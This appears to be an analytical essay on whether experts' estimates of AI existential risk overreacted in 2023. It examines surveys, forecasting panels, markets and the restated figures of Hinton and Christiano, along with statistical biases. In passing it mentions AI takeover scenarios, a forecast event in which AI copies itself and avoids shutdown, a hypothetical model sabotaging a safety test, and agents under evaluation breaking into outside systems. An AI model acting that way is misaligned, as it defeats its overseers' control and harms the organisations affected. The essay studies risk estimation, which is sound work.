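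She found some differences in participation, but they would not all bias the results in the same direction. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often, and their median estimates for extinction or disempowerment were higher. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the concern that expert surveys may also include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

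These checks are more reassuring about the level in one year than about the change between years. A bias cancels out when we subtract one survey from the next only if it stays the same, and this survey's bias may well be growing. Leading AI companies publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey, and Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks researchers at these companies are probably underrepresented. If those researchers differ from academics in how worried they are, their gradual disappearance from the sample would look like drift.

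The 2024 median is also more sensitive to who responded than the 2023 one. Grace calculates that even if the least concerned 5% of participants had dropped out in 2023, and another 5% had skipped the question, the true medians would still be 5%. They would hold because many respondents answered exactly 5%. In 2024, 51% of respondents across the three wordings answered 10% or higher, so removing a few worried respondents would bring the combined median back below 10%.

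Some researchers must have taken part more than once, and their answers would make a small panel within the series. AI Impacts publishes the data anonymously, so an outsider can't simply match each person's answers across surveys, but a future survey could ask participants for permission to link them.

The most recent poll of researchers comes from the publication Cybernews, which questioned 103 of them in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 9.7% expected AI to have an extremely negative impact on humanity in the long run. This is a share of people, so it isn't directly comparable to the 9% mean for "extremely bad" outcomes in the 2023 survey, which is an average probability. If every researcher gave such an outcome a 9% chance, the mean would be 9%, but none of them would say they expected it.

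### A tournament in 2022 and a panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has asked both AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on questions that have already been settled. In 2022 it held a tournament on threats to humanity. The medians for AI causing human extinction by 2100, as Grace and colleagues report them, were:

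- superforecasters: 0.38%
- experts on nuclear and biological risks: 2%
- AI experts: 3%
- general experts on existential risk: 4.75%

The answers behind these medians varied enormously. Even excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of the experts' and superforecasters' answers ranged from less than one in a million to 37%.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes as a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters. In May and June 2026, the Institute asked them about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median estimates for two scenarios. If AI progress is slow, so that by 2030 AI is only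 a capable assistant, the median estimate of the risk is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans, the medians for the same years are 1%, 5% and 10%.

These figures can't be compared directly with the AI experts' 3% from 2022. The rapid-scenario figure is more than three times as high and the slow-scenario figure is a third lower, but neither difference shows that views changed. The later question is about killing a tenth of humanity, which is much easier than killing everybody, so even a person whose views haven't changed should give a higher answer. The later figures are also conditional on a particular rate of AI progress, while the earlier ones aren't. A proper comparison would need estimates for the same event, by the same year, with no assumption about how fast AI improves.

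One way to calculate such an estimate is to weight the slow and rapid figures by the probability of each scenario, but the panel's published scenario "probabilities" are unsuitable as weights. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) points out that respondents did not give a probability for each scenario. They predicted what percentage of panelists would choose it at the end of 2030 as the best description of AI progress. The average prediction for rapid progress was 23%, which the Institute presented as a 23% chance.

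Someone could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. If we used her 23% as the weight for rapid progress, we would be counting a scenario that she thinks will not happen. Combining medians is also a problem, because the median answers for the two scenarios may come from different people.

The panel is still the most promising source here for future tests. It surveys the same people often enough to catch a jump that reverses within months. If it repeated one unconditional question with a fixed deadline, a researcher could see whether the people who raised their estimates most after an alarming event later lowered them most. It can't provide this test for 2023 because it began too late to record what its members thought before ChatGPT.

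The panel also forecasts smaller disasters, and people will be alive afterwards to score those forecasts. The median expert gives a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an event driven by AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster says 70% and the general public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters give about a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes before 2031. A good record on questions like this would make us trust the panel's judgement about AI somewhat more, but it would do little to settle whether 2% or 10% is right for a catastrophe millions of times deadlier.

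### Safety specialists and a Harvard audience

People who work on AI safety give much higher figures. In February 2026, before a summit for leaders and prominent thinkers in the field, 59 attendees gave probabilities for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 and agreed to share them. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Replacing only five of the 59 with people who held very different views could shift the median by several places in the ranking, and with a sample this size, the median can only be placed somewhere between about the 22nd and 38th answers.

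A 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk asked about a broader event than the 2026 question did. Its participants estimated how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. That could include a future in which humanity survives and stays in charge but misses most of its potential, which the 2026 question excludes. The 2021 question also had no cutoff at 2100. With these differences, a lower figure in 2026 would be compatible with growing alarm.

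Summit invitations go to people who are still working on the problem, so a specialist who decided in 2024 that the danger was exaggerated and moved to another field would not be there to lower the average. If enough people leave for this reason, the remaining group can look steadily more worried even while concern falls among everyone who was there in 2021.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) avoids part of this problem by surveying the same audience at Harvard before and after an event. It took its main question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, compared with the researchers' 16.2%, and its median was in the 40–60% range. The study attributes the gap mostly to who chose to attend, along with changes in the wording, the use of ranges instead of exact numbers, and more than two years of AI progress.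 Treating the two surveys as a series would make p(doom) appear to have more than tripled.

The design comes close to a direct test of the rule, since people who go to an event about AI risk know roughly what they will hear and should already have allowed for it. But the whole audience hears the same arguments, so one event counts as only one case. The design also doesn't show whether a change over an evening lasts until the following week. Answers are recorded in ranges as wide as 40–60%, so a move from 42% to 58% doesn't show up, while a move from 39% to 41% looks like a large jump.

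### Why extinction markets are hard to read

Forecasting platforms could provide daily estimates, which surveys lack. Metaculus, where people forecast for points, has a daily record of forecasts for when general AI will arrive. Grace and colleagues report that the median forecast was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. These forecasts again concern dates rather than risk, and the group of forecasters partly changed between 2023 and 2025.

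Prices are much harder to interpret when the event is human extinction. A ticket that pays $1 if AI has killed everyone by 2100 is worthless whether its holder thinks the chance of extinction is 50% or zero, because nobody would be alive to collect the dollar. Either holder should be happy to sell it at any price above zero, so we could infer almost nothing about traders' beliefs from a price of 1 cent.

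The opposite ticket, which pays $1 in 2100 if humanity survives, is no better as a measure of risk. It pays in every future in which its owner could use the money, so a pessimist and an optimist should value it about equally. Both would pay far less than $1 because of the long wait. Someone who could earn 5% a year elsewhere should pay less than 3 cents for it in 2026, which might be misread as a 97% chance of extinction.

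Manifold uses play money, which removes the problem of interest, but a trader who bets against extinction will still never lose, whatever she believes, and she should keep doing it if she cares about her ranking. Others may report their honest opinion because so little is at stake. The price depends on how many of each are trading, and it can drift when the mixture changes. Markets such as Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) avoid this difficulty because people will live to see the result, but they are bets about opinion, in this case whether the median in a later AI Impacts survey will exceed 5%.

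### The series compared

| Series | Change | Same people? | Verdict on drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, "extremely bad" outcome, 2022 to 2023 | Median 5% both times; mean 14% to 9% | No, new samples | No sign of a 2023 rise that could later reverse |
| AI Impacts, extinction or disempowerment, 2023 to 2024 | Median 5% to 10%; mean 16.2% to 18.3% | No, new samples | Slight rise; too imprecise to detect a fading overreaction |
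| AI Impacts, year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, 2022 to 2024 | 2060, then 2047, then 2042 | No, new samples | No reversal, but this measures timing |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 tournament and 2026 panel | None that these figures allow | No matched answers | None possible; the events and conditions differ |
| AI safety specialists, 2021 and 2026 | Not comparable; median 25% in 2026 | No, different groups | None possible; the event and deadline differ |
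| Harvard audience, before and after one event | Mean of 50.5% beforehand | Yes, the same audience | Too short to show drift over years |
| Metaculus, arrival of general AI, 2023 to 2025 | 2039 to 2031 | Only partly | No reversal, but this measures timing |

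## Individual restatements and how they mislead

Testing whether a person's estimate rose in 2023 and later reversed requires three comparable figures from that person, from before, during and after the rise. Many of the people who raised the alarm in 2023 still give interviews, but comparing what they say now with what they said then leaves out the figure from before the rise. Geoffrey Hinton has restated his estimate repeatedly, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano was giving figures before ChatGPT came out, but neither has given comparable figures for all three periods.

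### Hinton's 10%

In 2023, Hinton put the risk from AI at about 10%. In December 2024, a BBC radio programme asked whether his views had changed. "Not really, 10% to 20%," he said, and when the interviewer asked whether the odds had gone up, he replied, "If anything." The Indian broadcaster NDTV called this an increase, and the Irish Examiner ran the headline *'Godfather of AI' shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*. The two figures may also refer to different events. The Irish Examiner describes the earlier 10% as the chance of a catastrophic outcome for humanity, whereas the new figure was for extinction within three decades.

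In September 2026, just after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the BBC's Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton whether there was a "greater than 10% chance" of AI killing all humans within a decade. He said nobody knew how to estimate it, but 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable* (2026). NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* adds that he thought it "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%.

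About two weeks later he told NDTV that the risk of catastrophic harm was 10–20%, without giving a timeframe. NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* reports that he called this a gut feeling. By mid-October he had also told the Guardian that the chance of extinction in the coming decades was 10–20%, according to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, a Chinese account of the interview.

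For three years Hinton has said either 10% or 10–20%, which looks steady, but he was talking about extinction on some occasions and catastrophe on others. He also gave a deadline of ten years, thirty years, "decades" or none at all. His statements from December 2024 and October 2026 match most closely, but he made both after the rise we want to test.

### Christiano's 10–20% and 50%

Christiano worked on safety at OpenAI until 2021 and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. In Filan (2021), a December podcast interview, he guessed that failing to align AI (make it try to do what people want) makes the future "10% or 20% worse" in expectation. This is an expected loss, not the probability of a disaster. A 15% expected loss might mean a 15% chance of losing everything, or a 50% chance of losing 30% of what humanity could have achieved.

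In spring 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted him from another podcast, where he put the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die at 10–20%. In the same interview, he gave "a 50-50 chance of doom" for the period shortly after AI reaches human level. A few weeks earlier, Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten (2023) had listed his estimate as 10–20%, alongside other people's, without saying what it was for.

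A reader who compared the 2021 interview with Alexander's list would conclude that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had no effect on Christiano, while one who compared it with the "50-50" figure would conclude that he had panicked.

Christiano tried to clear up the confusion in 2023 by giving separate probabilities for separate events. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, the chance that a takeover kills most humans at 11%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. He also thought the AI systems humans build had a 15% chance of taking over, given the efforts people would make to prevent it, and more like a 50% chance if nobody made any effort.

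His next widely noticed public statement on the subject came in September 2026, when he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit. In *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Raj quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He gave no number. In a lecture that November, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He thought a takeover would be something like a coin flip if we built AI as quickly and easily as we could. For realistic policies, he said only that the risk was "exceptionally high" and that someone might put it at 10%, 50% or 90%.

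The coin flip is close to the 50% he gave in 2023 for a world that makes no effort to prevent takeover. So his view of the danger of unrestrained AI development may have hardly changed, though building AI as fast as possible isn't quite the same as making no effort to prevent takeover.

His expectations about timing have changed enormously. In 2021 he gave a 5–10% chance that within ten years AI would be doing most human work much faster and taking over most jobs. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes him as giving about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a single year if developers do not slow down. If superintelligence carried a 50% risk of losing control, the risk for that year would be about 17%. This fits his statement in the same interview that the risk would be well over 10% if developers went full speed ahead. His overall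 estimate for the year was closer to 10% than to 1%. So he could have become much more alarmed about the near future just by expecting superintelligence sooner. He says the most obvious mistake in his past predictions was underestimating the speed of progress.

### How many sequences are usable?

Even less is on record for the other well-known people. In July 2023, Yoshua Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 20%. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes his warning to Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that dangerous models that could evade human control are "on the horizon", but gives no new probability. It also covers Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Alexander's list put at over 90%. Yudkowsky now avoids percentages and argues that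 everyone dies if companies build superhuman AI with present methods.

| Person | Up to 2023 | 2024 to 2026 | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 2023: 10%, catastrophic outcome, no deadline | December 2024: 10–20%, extinction within 30 years. September 2026: 10%, extinction within ten years; then 10–20%, catastrophic harm, no deadline. October 2026: 10–20%, extinction in the coming decades | Irish Examiner; NDTV Profit; DoNews |
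| Christiano | December 2021: future 10–20% worse in expectation. Spring 2023: 10–20%, takeover with many or most people dead; 50%, doom soon after human-level AI | September 2026: **words only**. November 2026: 50%, takeover if we build AI the fastest way; nearer 10% than 1%, loss of control within a year | Filan; Fortune; Raj; Christiano; thezvi |
| Bengio | July 2023: about 20%, catastrophic outcome | March 2026: **words only** | For 2026, International Business Times Australia |
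| Yudkowsky | March 2023: over 90%, second-hand, event unclear | 2026: **words only** | Astral Codex Ten; International Business Times Australia |
| Amodei | Possibly 10–25%, civilisational catastrophe, undated | 2025: 25%, things go "really, really badly" | International Business Times Australia; Axios |
| Musk | Unclear | As high as 20%, undated | Axios |

None of these six people has three comparable figures, so none provides a usable sequence. Only Christiano has figures from all three periods, and they measure different things. Amodei has only two figures, even if his undated range comes from 2023. Joe Carlsmith revised his estimate of one claim, but both of his figures came before ChatGPT. Detecting an overreaction the size of Lena's would take about 66 independent sequences, even if every question had a known answer.

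Filling the gaps by turning words into numbers would be arbitrary. For example, Christiano says a person describing the same risk he calls "high risk" might put it anywhere from 10% to 90%.

### Thirty years and ten years

In 2024, Hinton gave a 10–20% chance of extinction within thirty years, and in 2026 he gave a 10% chance within ten years. The percentage stayed the same or fell slightly, but a 10% risk over ten years is much more alarming than a 10% risk over thirty.

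If the danger is the same every year, a probability p over T years corresponds to a probability over t years of

1 − (1 − p)^(t/T)

A 10% risk over thirty years is then about 3.5% per decade, and a 20% risk is about 7.2%. On this conversion, Hinton's estimate for one decade rose from 3.5–7.2% to 10%, an increase by a factor of 1.4 to 2.9.

Within weeks, in October 2026, he was back to 10–20% over the coming decades. If he meant three decades, this conversion implies that his estimate for one decade had fallen back to its 2024 level, which is a strange result.

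More likely, he doesn't think the danger is the same every year. Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) reports that his time horizon has shrunk from 30–50 years to 10–20 years, and then to perhaps ten years or less. Suppose he thinks all the danger comes when AI surpasses humans, and that it is 15% whenever that happens. When he expected this in ten to twenty years, his estimate should have been roughly zero for the next ten years and 15% for the next thirty. If he now thinks it equally likely to happen at any time in the next twelve years, his ten-year estimate should be 12.5%, and his thirty-year estimate should still be 15%. Both of his 2026 statements fit this view.

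A long or missing deadline makes people's estimates look more stable than they are, because it hides changes in timing. Repeating the same percentage with a shorter deadline can hide a rise, and repeating it with a longer one can hide a fall. We can't correct for this from a single percentage, but we can if the speaker also gives a figure for a second deadline or says when they expect the danger to come.

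Newspapers also change deadlines by accident. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that extinction was more than 10% likely "within the next decade". *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports this correctly in the body, but the summary at the top gives the deadline as "this decade", which ends a little over three years after he spoke. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance by the end of 2029 would mean about a 27% chance over ten years.

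### When nobody has changed their mind

Christiano warned in 2023 that he gives different numbers on different days, and that new evidence usually isn't the reason. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. If those answers are equally likely, they have a standard deviation of about 13.5 points. Augenblick and Rabin thought errors of about that size implausible among their forecasters, but they may be common in p(doom) estimates.

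To see what they do to a test for overreaction, suppose a person's credence stays at c for years, but every figure she publishes contains an independent error. Her three figures are c + e₀, c + e₁ and c + e₂, so the changes between them are

e₁ − e₀ and e₂ − e₁

The middle error, e₁, appears in both changes with opposite signs. If each error has variance s², the covariance of the two changes is −s² and each change has variance 2s². Their correlation is therefore

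−s² / 2s² = −1/2

The line relating later changes to the 2023 change would also have a slope of −1/2, so on average half of every apparent rise would disappear by the next interview. Someone looking for overreaction would look for this same pattern. Lena, who did overreact, lost only a tenth of her error after checking for a warning sign.

Real changes of mind weaken the effect but don't remove it. Suppose people's credences really changed in 2023, by amounts with a standard deviation of 5 points, and their published figures contain errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. Even with no overreaction, the slope would be −9/(25 + 18), or about −0.21.

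A researcher can fix this by asking everyone twice in 2023, some weeks apart. She measures the rise up to the first answer and the later change from the second, so an error in either answer affects only one of the two measurements. Published interviews rarely include two answers from the same person a few weeks apart.

Following only the people whose estimates rose most makes the problem worse. Imagine a thousand people whose credence is always 10%, and whose reports have errors with a standard deviation of 4 points. A journalist picks the hundred whose figures rose most between 2022 and 2023. On average, these hundred report 5% in 2022, 15% in 2023, and 10% the next time they are asked. The journalist will think they panicked and then partly recovered, even though their credence never changed.

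Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. It makes rises appear to fade, and we can avoid it by choosing whom to follow before looking at how much their figures rose. The people in the table weren't chosen that way, since most of them are well known in this debate because they were so worried in 2023. Alexander's list is a slightly better starting point because it also includes calmer people, such as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson at 2% and the philosopher Will MacAskill at 3%. But he drew it up in March 2023, after the rise had begun, and included only people who took the risk seriously.

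### Who gives a new figure, and when

Derbyshire took the 10% and the ten-year deadline in her question from news of an estimate Hubinger had just published. Hinton was agreeing that someone else's number was reasonable. He might also have agreed with 5% or 20% if she had asked about those instead.

People tend to give risk estimates when an interviewer asks, when they are alarmed, or when they want somebody to act. Christiano was in government from 2024 to 2026, then gave three lectures arguing that we should probably slow AI development. Rob Wiblin, who introduced the lectures, said he had been frustrated by how little Christiano had published in recent years. Christiano would have had much less reason to give the lectures if he had become less worried in 2025.

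Suppose a hundred people each estimated the risk at 15% in 2023. By 2026, half have risen to 20% and half have fallen to 10%, so the average is still 15%. If 40% of the more worried half publish a new figure and only 10% of the calmer half do, the published average will be 18%, and the group will seem to have become more alarmed. If we know nothing about what the other 75 people think, the true average could be anywhere from 4.5% to 79.5%.

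The bias could also go the other way. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has been campaigning against the warnings and put the chance of AI destroying the world by 2030 at zero. If sceptics became the keenest to give interviews, published estimates would fall even if nobody's opinion changed.

The spring of 2023 and September 2026 were both periods of intense public alarm about AI. If someone's worry faded in between and came back with the headlines, their estimates from those two periods would be similar and wouldn't show the dip. This makes the fading-attention explanation particularly hard to test with interviews, because journalists don't usually ask for p(doom) when no one is paying attention to it.

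People may also become more candid. A reader commenting on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the 2021 post in which Carlsmith shared his report, objected that public estimates understated how worried researchers were. In 2017, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had put the risk of a severe catastrophe from machine intelligence within a century at between 1% and 10%. The commenter had claimed that same year, based on private correspondence with researchers, that more than 80% of specialists put the risk above 10%. In 2026, Coxon similarly accused executives of choosing sensible-sounding words for the press while expressing fear in private.

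If people understated their estimates before ChatGPT and stopped doing so in 2023, their published figures would have risen even though they hadn't changed their minds. We would have no reason to expect the figures to fall afterwards, so the rise would look like a justified and lasting update. We could correct for this only with private estimates recorded at the time, which a few people may have in old emails.

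### Repeated and reprinted numbers

Hinton told the Guardian that he wasn't making a prediction. He gives a number to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, and he compares it to hearing that a car has a 10% chance of overturning, in which case you wouldn't get in. He may repeat the same number for as long as he wants to give the warning, even if his credence changes. His range can also hide a large change, since someone who moves from 11% to 19% has nearly doubled her odds but can still say "10–20%".

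Carlsmith suspects that embarrassment also keeps people close to their old numbers. Suppose that soon after 2023 someone's credence falls from 15% to 5%, but in each interview she gives a weighted average, 70% her previous public figure and 30% her current credence. She will say 12%, then 9.9%, then 8.4%. After three interviews, her public figure still leaves out about a third of the fall. Her figures keep falling, so she looks like the slow-moving economic forecasters Nordhaus studied, even though she changed her mind all at once. Staying close to old figures in this way can partly or wholly cancel the effect of random errors on the slope, so a slope of zero doesn't prove that the published figures are accurate.

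We can't remove this bias from figures that people have already published. In a new survey, we could avoid reminding respondents of their old answers. Or we could ask for the component probabilities separately, such as the chance that AI surpasses humans by 2040 and the chance of disaster if it does, and then multiply them.

Reprinting creates an even more misleading appearance of stability, because an old figure can look new. International Business Times Australia printed Amodei's 10–25% without a date, beside estimates from that week. A researcher who recorded the midpoint, 17.5%, as Amodei's view in September 2026 would think Amodei had become less worried since telling Axios 25% the year before. If the range is older than the Axios figure, he may have become more worried. The two statements also describe the event differently, so he may not have changed his mind at all.

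In its summary of the Guardian interview, DoNews reported that Hinton's estimate rose from 10% in 2023 to 10–20% "now", which makes a figure he had already given in December 2024 look like a new increase. Researchers can correct errors like this by tracing each figure to when the person first gave it, recording the date and the exact question, and counting it once.

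## Telling new evidence from the correction of an old error

Suppose several hundred people had given a credence in the same claim, with the same deadline, in 2022, 2023 and 2026. Suppose also that none of them had rounded, repeated an old number or stopped giving interviews once they calmed down. Even with this faultless record, we couldn't tell from their figures whether they had overreacted in 2023, because they all lived through the same three years.

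### One history

Conservation of expected evidence concerns an average over all possible futures. After June 2023, AI progress could have stalled, governments could have agreed on a long pause, or a company could have caught its own model sabotaging a safety test. Someone whose risk estimate was 15% that month would have reached a different estimate in each of these futures. Only the average across all possible futures, weighted by how likely she thought each one was, had to be 15%. Since only one future happened, nobody can observe the estimates she would have given in the others.

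Surveying more people doesn't help much. If a thousand copies of Lena were all waiting for the same warning sign, their estimates would all change by the same amount, whatever they found. We would know the average change very precisely, but it would still reflect a single observation.

Real people react differently from each other, so a survey is worth somewhat more than one observation. If each person's change has variance σ², and the changes of any two people have correlation ρ, the average change among n people has variance

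σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

With a thousand people and a correlation of 0.5, this is about half of σ², the same as for two people who read entirely separate news. With a correlation of 0.1, the thousand people provide about as much information as ten independent people. Adding respondents shrinks only the second term in the brackets. Detecting an overreaction like Lena's takes about 970 independent cases, so a rise or fall that everyone shared after 2023 can't by itself show whether the 2023 estimates were an overreaction.

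### What had people already expected?

We can do better if people wrote down their expectations beforehand. The limit that applied to Katja Grace's waterfall applies to any event E:

P(H|E) ≤ P(H)/P(E)

Suppose someone put the risk at 15% in 2023 and thought it 90% likely that AI would improve as much as it did. That improvement could raise her estimate to at most 16.7%. If she had thought it only 25% likely, it could raise her estimate to as much as 60%. So an event can justify a large rise only if it was surprising, though surprise alone doesn't require one. The limit on falls is looser. Reassuring news that she had thought 90% likely could lower her estimate from 15% to 5.6%, but only if she had thought doom was certain without it.

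AI progress in these years seems to have surprised both experts and superforecasters. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported gold-medal scores in 2025. A secondary account, You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, says a follow-up found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that then occurred. In 2026 the Institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert on its current panel was also substantially underestimating progress.

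If we accept the 9.7%, a superforecaster at the group's 2022 median of 0.38% could have raised her estimate to as much as 3.9% because of those results, but only if she had thought extinction was impossible without them, which is a strange view. Most people who were surprised by the progress could have justified only a much smaller increase.

They also needed to think that the progress mattered for the risk of catastrophe. In spring 2023 Rosenberg and colleagues asked a group of sceptics how their estimates would change if AI passed a test of coding ability by 2030. Their median was 0.12% whether or not it passed. A group of people worried about AI gave a median of 20% if AI solved novel mathematical problems and about 24% if it did not, so success would have slightly lowered their estimates, if anything. A member of the sceptical group who now estimates 5%, and cites better coding models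 as the reason, is not reacting as the group said it would, and may be correcting an old error or making a new one.

Other events of 2024 to 2026 are harder to score because people disagree about whether they should raise or lower risk estimates. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under evaluation had broken into the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic also voluntarily withheld its Mythos model. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel took this as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived, while others argued that voluntary restraint by companies makes government action less necessary. The panel's optimists and pessimists did agree that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt.

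Some of the news was reassuring. In June 2026 the panel was still forecasting whether and when AI would cause a major disaster, which suggests that none had happened yet. Some members expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, so even an alarming incident could be partly reassuring to them.

Governments had also begun to act, and we can compare this with a forecast. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. The survey closed on 10 June 2026. Two days later the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count as restricting a first release, because Anthropic had already released them, but an expert who had given 25% might reasonably have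 been surprised to see something so similar within the week. Whether it should have made her more or less worried depends on how likely she would have said catastrophe was if governments stepped in.

### Recording the answer in advance

To separate new evidence from old errors, a researcher therefore needs three numbers from a forecaster before the event: the probability of the event, the probability of catastrophe if it happens, and the probability of catastrophe if it doesn't. Once the outcome is known, the researcher asks the forecaster for a new estimate of the probability of catastrophe and compares it with the earlier estimate for that outcome.

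Joe Carlsmith illustrates the problem with a bet. He imagines someone who puts the probability of doom at 18% today and says that a "scary smart" GPT-6 would raise her estimate to 20%. She agrees to sell a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if there is doom. The sale goes ahead only if GPT-6 is scary smart, and she expects to value the ticket at $20 in that case. GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, but her estimate rises to 50%, so she has to sell for $30 a ticket that she now values at $50.

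Her estimate has risen by 32 points, and her earlier answers let us divide the rise:

50 − 18 = (20 − 18) + (50 − 20)

The first bracket is the 2-point change she had said a scary-smart GPT-6 would justify. The other 30 points must have another cause. She may have failed to imagine GPT-6 properly when she said 20%, or she may be panicking now. She may also have learned from other AI news that year.

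This last possibility means that even a perfectly coherent person will rarely land exactly on her stated figure. She should land on it on average, across all the other news that might accompany the event, but everyone in the survey again sees the same other news. Recording more events in advance helps, provided the researcher also asks about them in combination, because separate answers don't determine how far someone should move if several events happen. Suppose someone at 20% says that either of two events would bring her to 28%. If both happen, she should stay at 28% if one event was bound to accompany the other, but go to about 38% if they are independent pieces of evidence.

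### The sceptics and the worried

Rosenberg and his coauthors collected numbers of this kind in April and May 2023, when public alarm was at its height. They brought together 22 people for eight weeks in an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the risk of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The eleven worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended many of them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

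Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* estimated the chance that by 2100 AI causes extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This excludes futures in which people survive in comfort under the permanent control of AI. A commenter on the report thought the emphasis on extinction was possibly misleading, because they considered extinction perhaps one-fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

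The groups then proposed events that might change their minds, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. For each event, participants estimated how likely it was and what the risk would be if it happened. The table shows the median estimates for six of the events. METR is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

| Event | Worried: chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if not |
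|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| A theoretical solution to alignment that most experts accept | 5% | 2% | 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
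| The median superforecaster reaches 5% | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| AI passes the coding test | 65% | 25% | 16% | 70% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

The medians in a row can come from different people, so they need not average out as one person's credences should. The figures from one worried participant, whom the report calls Yael, do average out. Yael's estimate was 22.9%, and Yael gave the METR finding a 31.5% chance. The finding would raise the estimate to 30.5%, and its absence by the end of 2030 would lower it to 19.4%. The possible rise is more than twice as large as the possible fall but less than half as likely, so the two cancel, at about 2.4 points each when weighted by probability.

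The researchers did not ask for the estimate if an event failed to happen. They worked it out from the other answers:

P(H|not-E) = [P(H) − P(E) × P(H|E)] / P(not-E)

Asking for only one conditional estimate saves participants time, but it makes each person's figures fit the rule automatically. A mistake shows up only if the answers imply an impossible value, such as a negative probability. A future study would have to ask for both conditional estimates to find people whose figures break the rule.

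Learning whether the METR finding had appeared would bring the two sides closer together than learning the outcome of any other event, but the researchers expected it to close only about one point of a gap of nearly 23 for a typical pair. Most of this would come from worried people lowering their estimates if the finding never appeared. The sceptics would increase theirs tenfold if it did, but they thought that only 1% likely.

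The worried participants also disagreed about what the finding would mean. One would raise their estimate by ten points because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner. Another would become a bit less worried because people would have tested the systems well enough to notice. An outside analyst would probably have treated the finding as alarming news for everybody and then misread the second person's lower estimate as the correction of an old error.

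Participants did not expect to learn much by 2030. For at least half of the worried group, the answer to the best question was worth at least about 5% as much as being told whether AI causes a catastrophe. For at least half of the sceptics, it was worth at least about 10% as much. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the 5% with a person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of some event at 20%. This person would lower the risk estimate to 6.2% if the event happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. If the person's evidence warranted an estimate of only 15%, learning whether the event happened would lower the estimate by about half a point on average. Evidence that these forecasters considered unusually informative would therefore correct little of a ten-point overreaction.

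### Six people who became less worried

During the eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, while newspapers that spring were reporting a sudden rise in alarm about AI.

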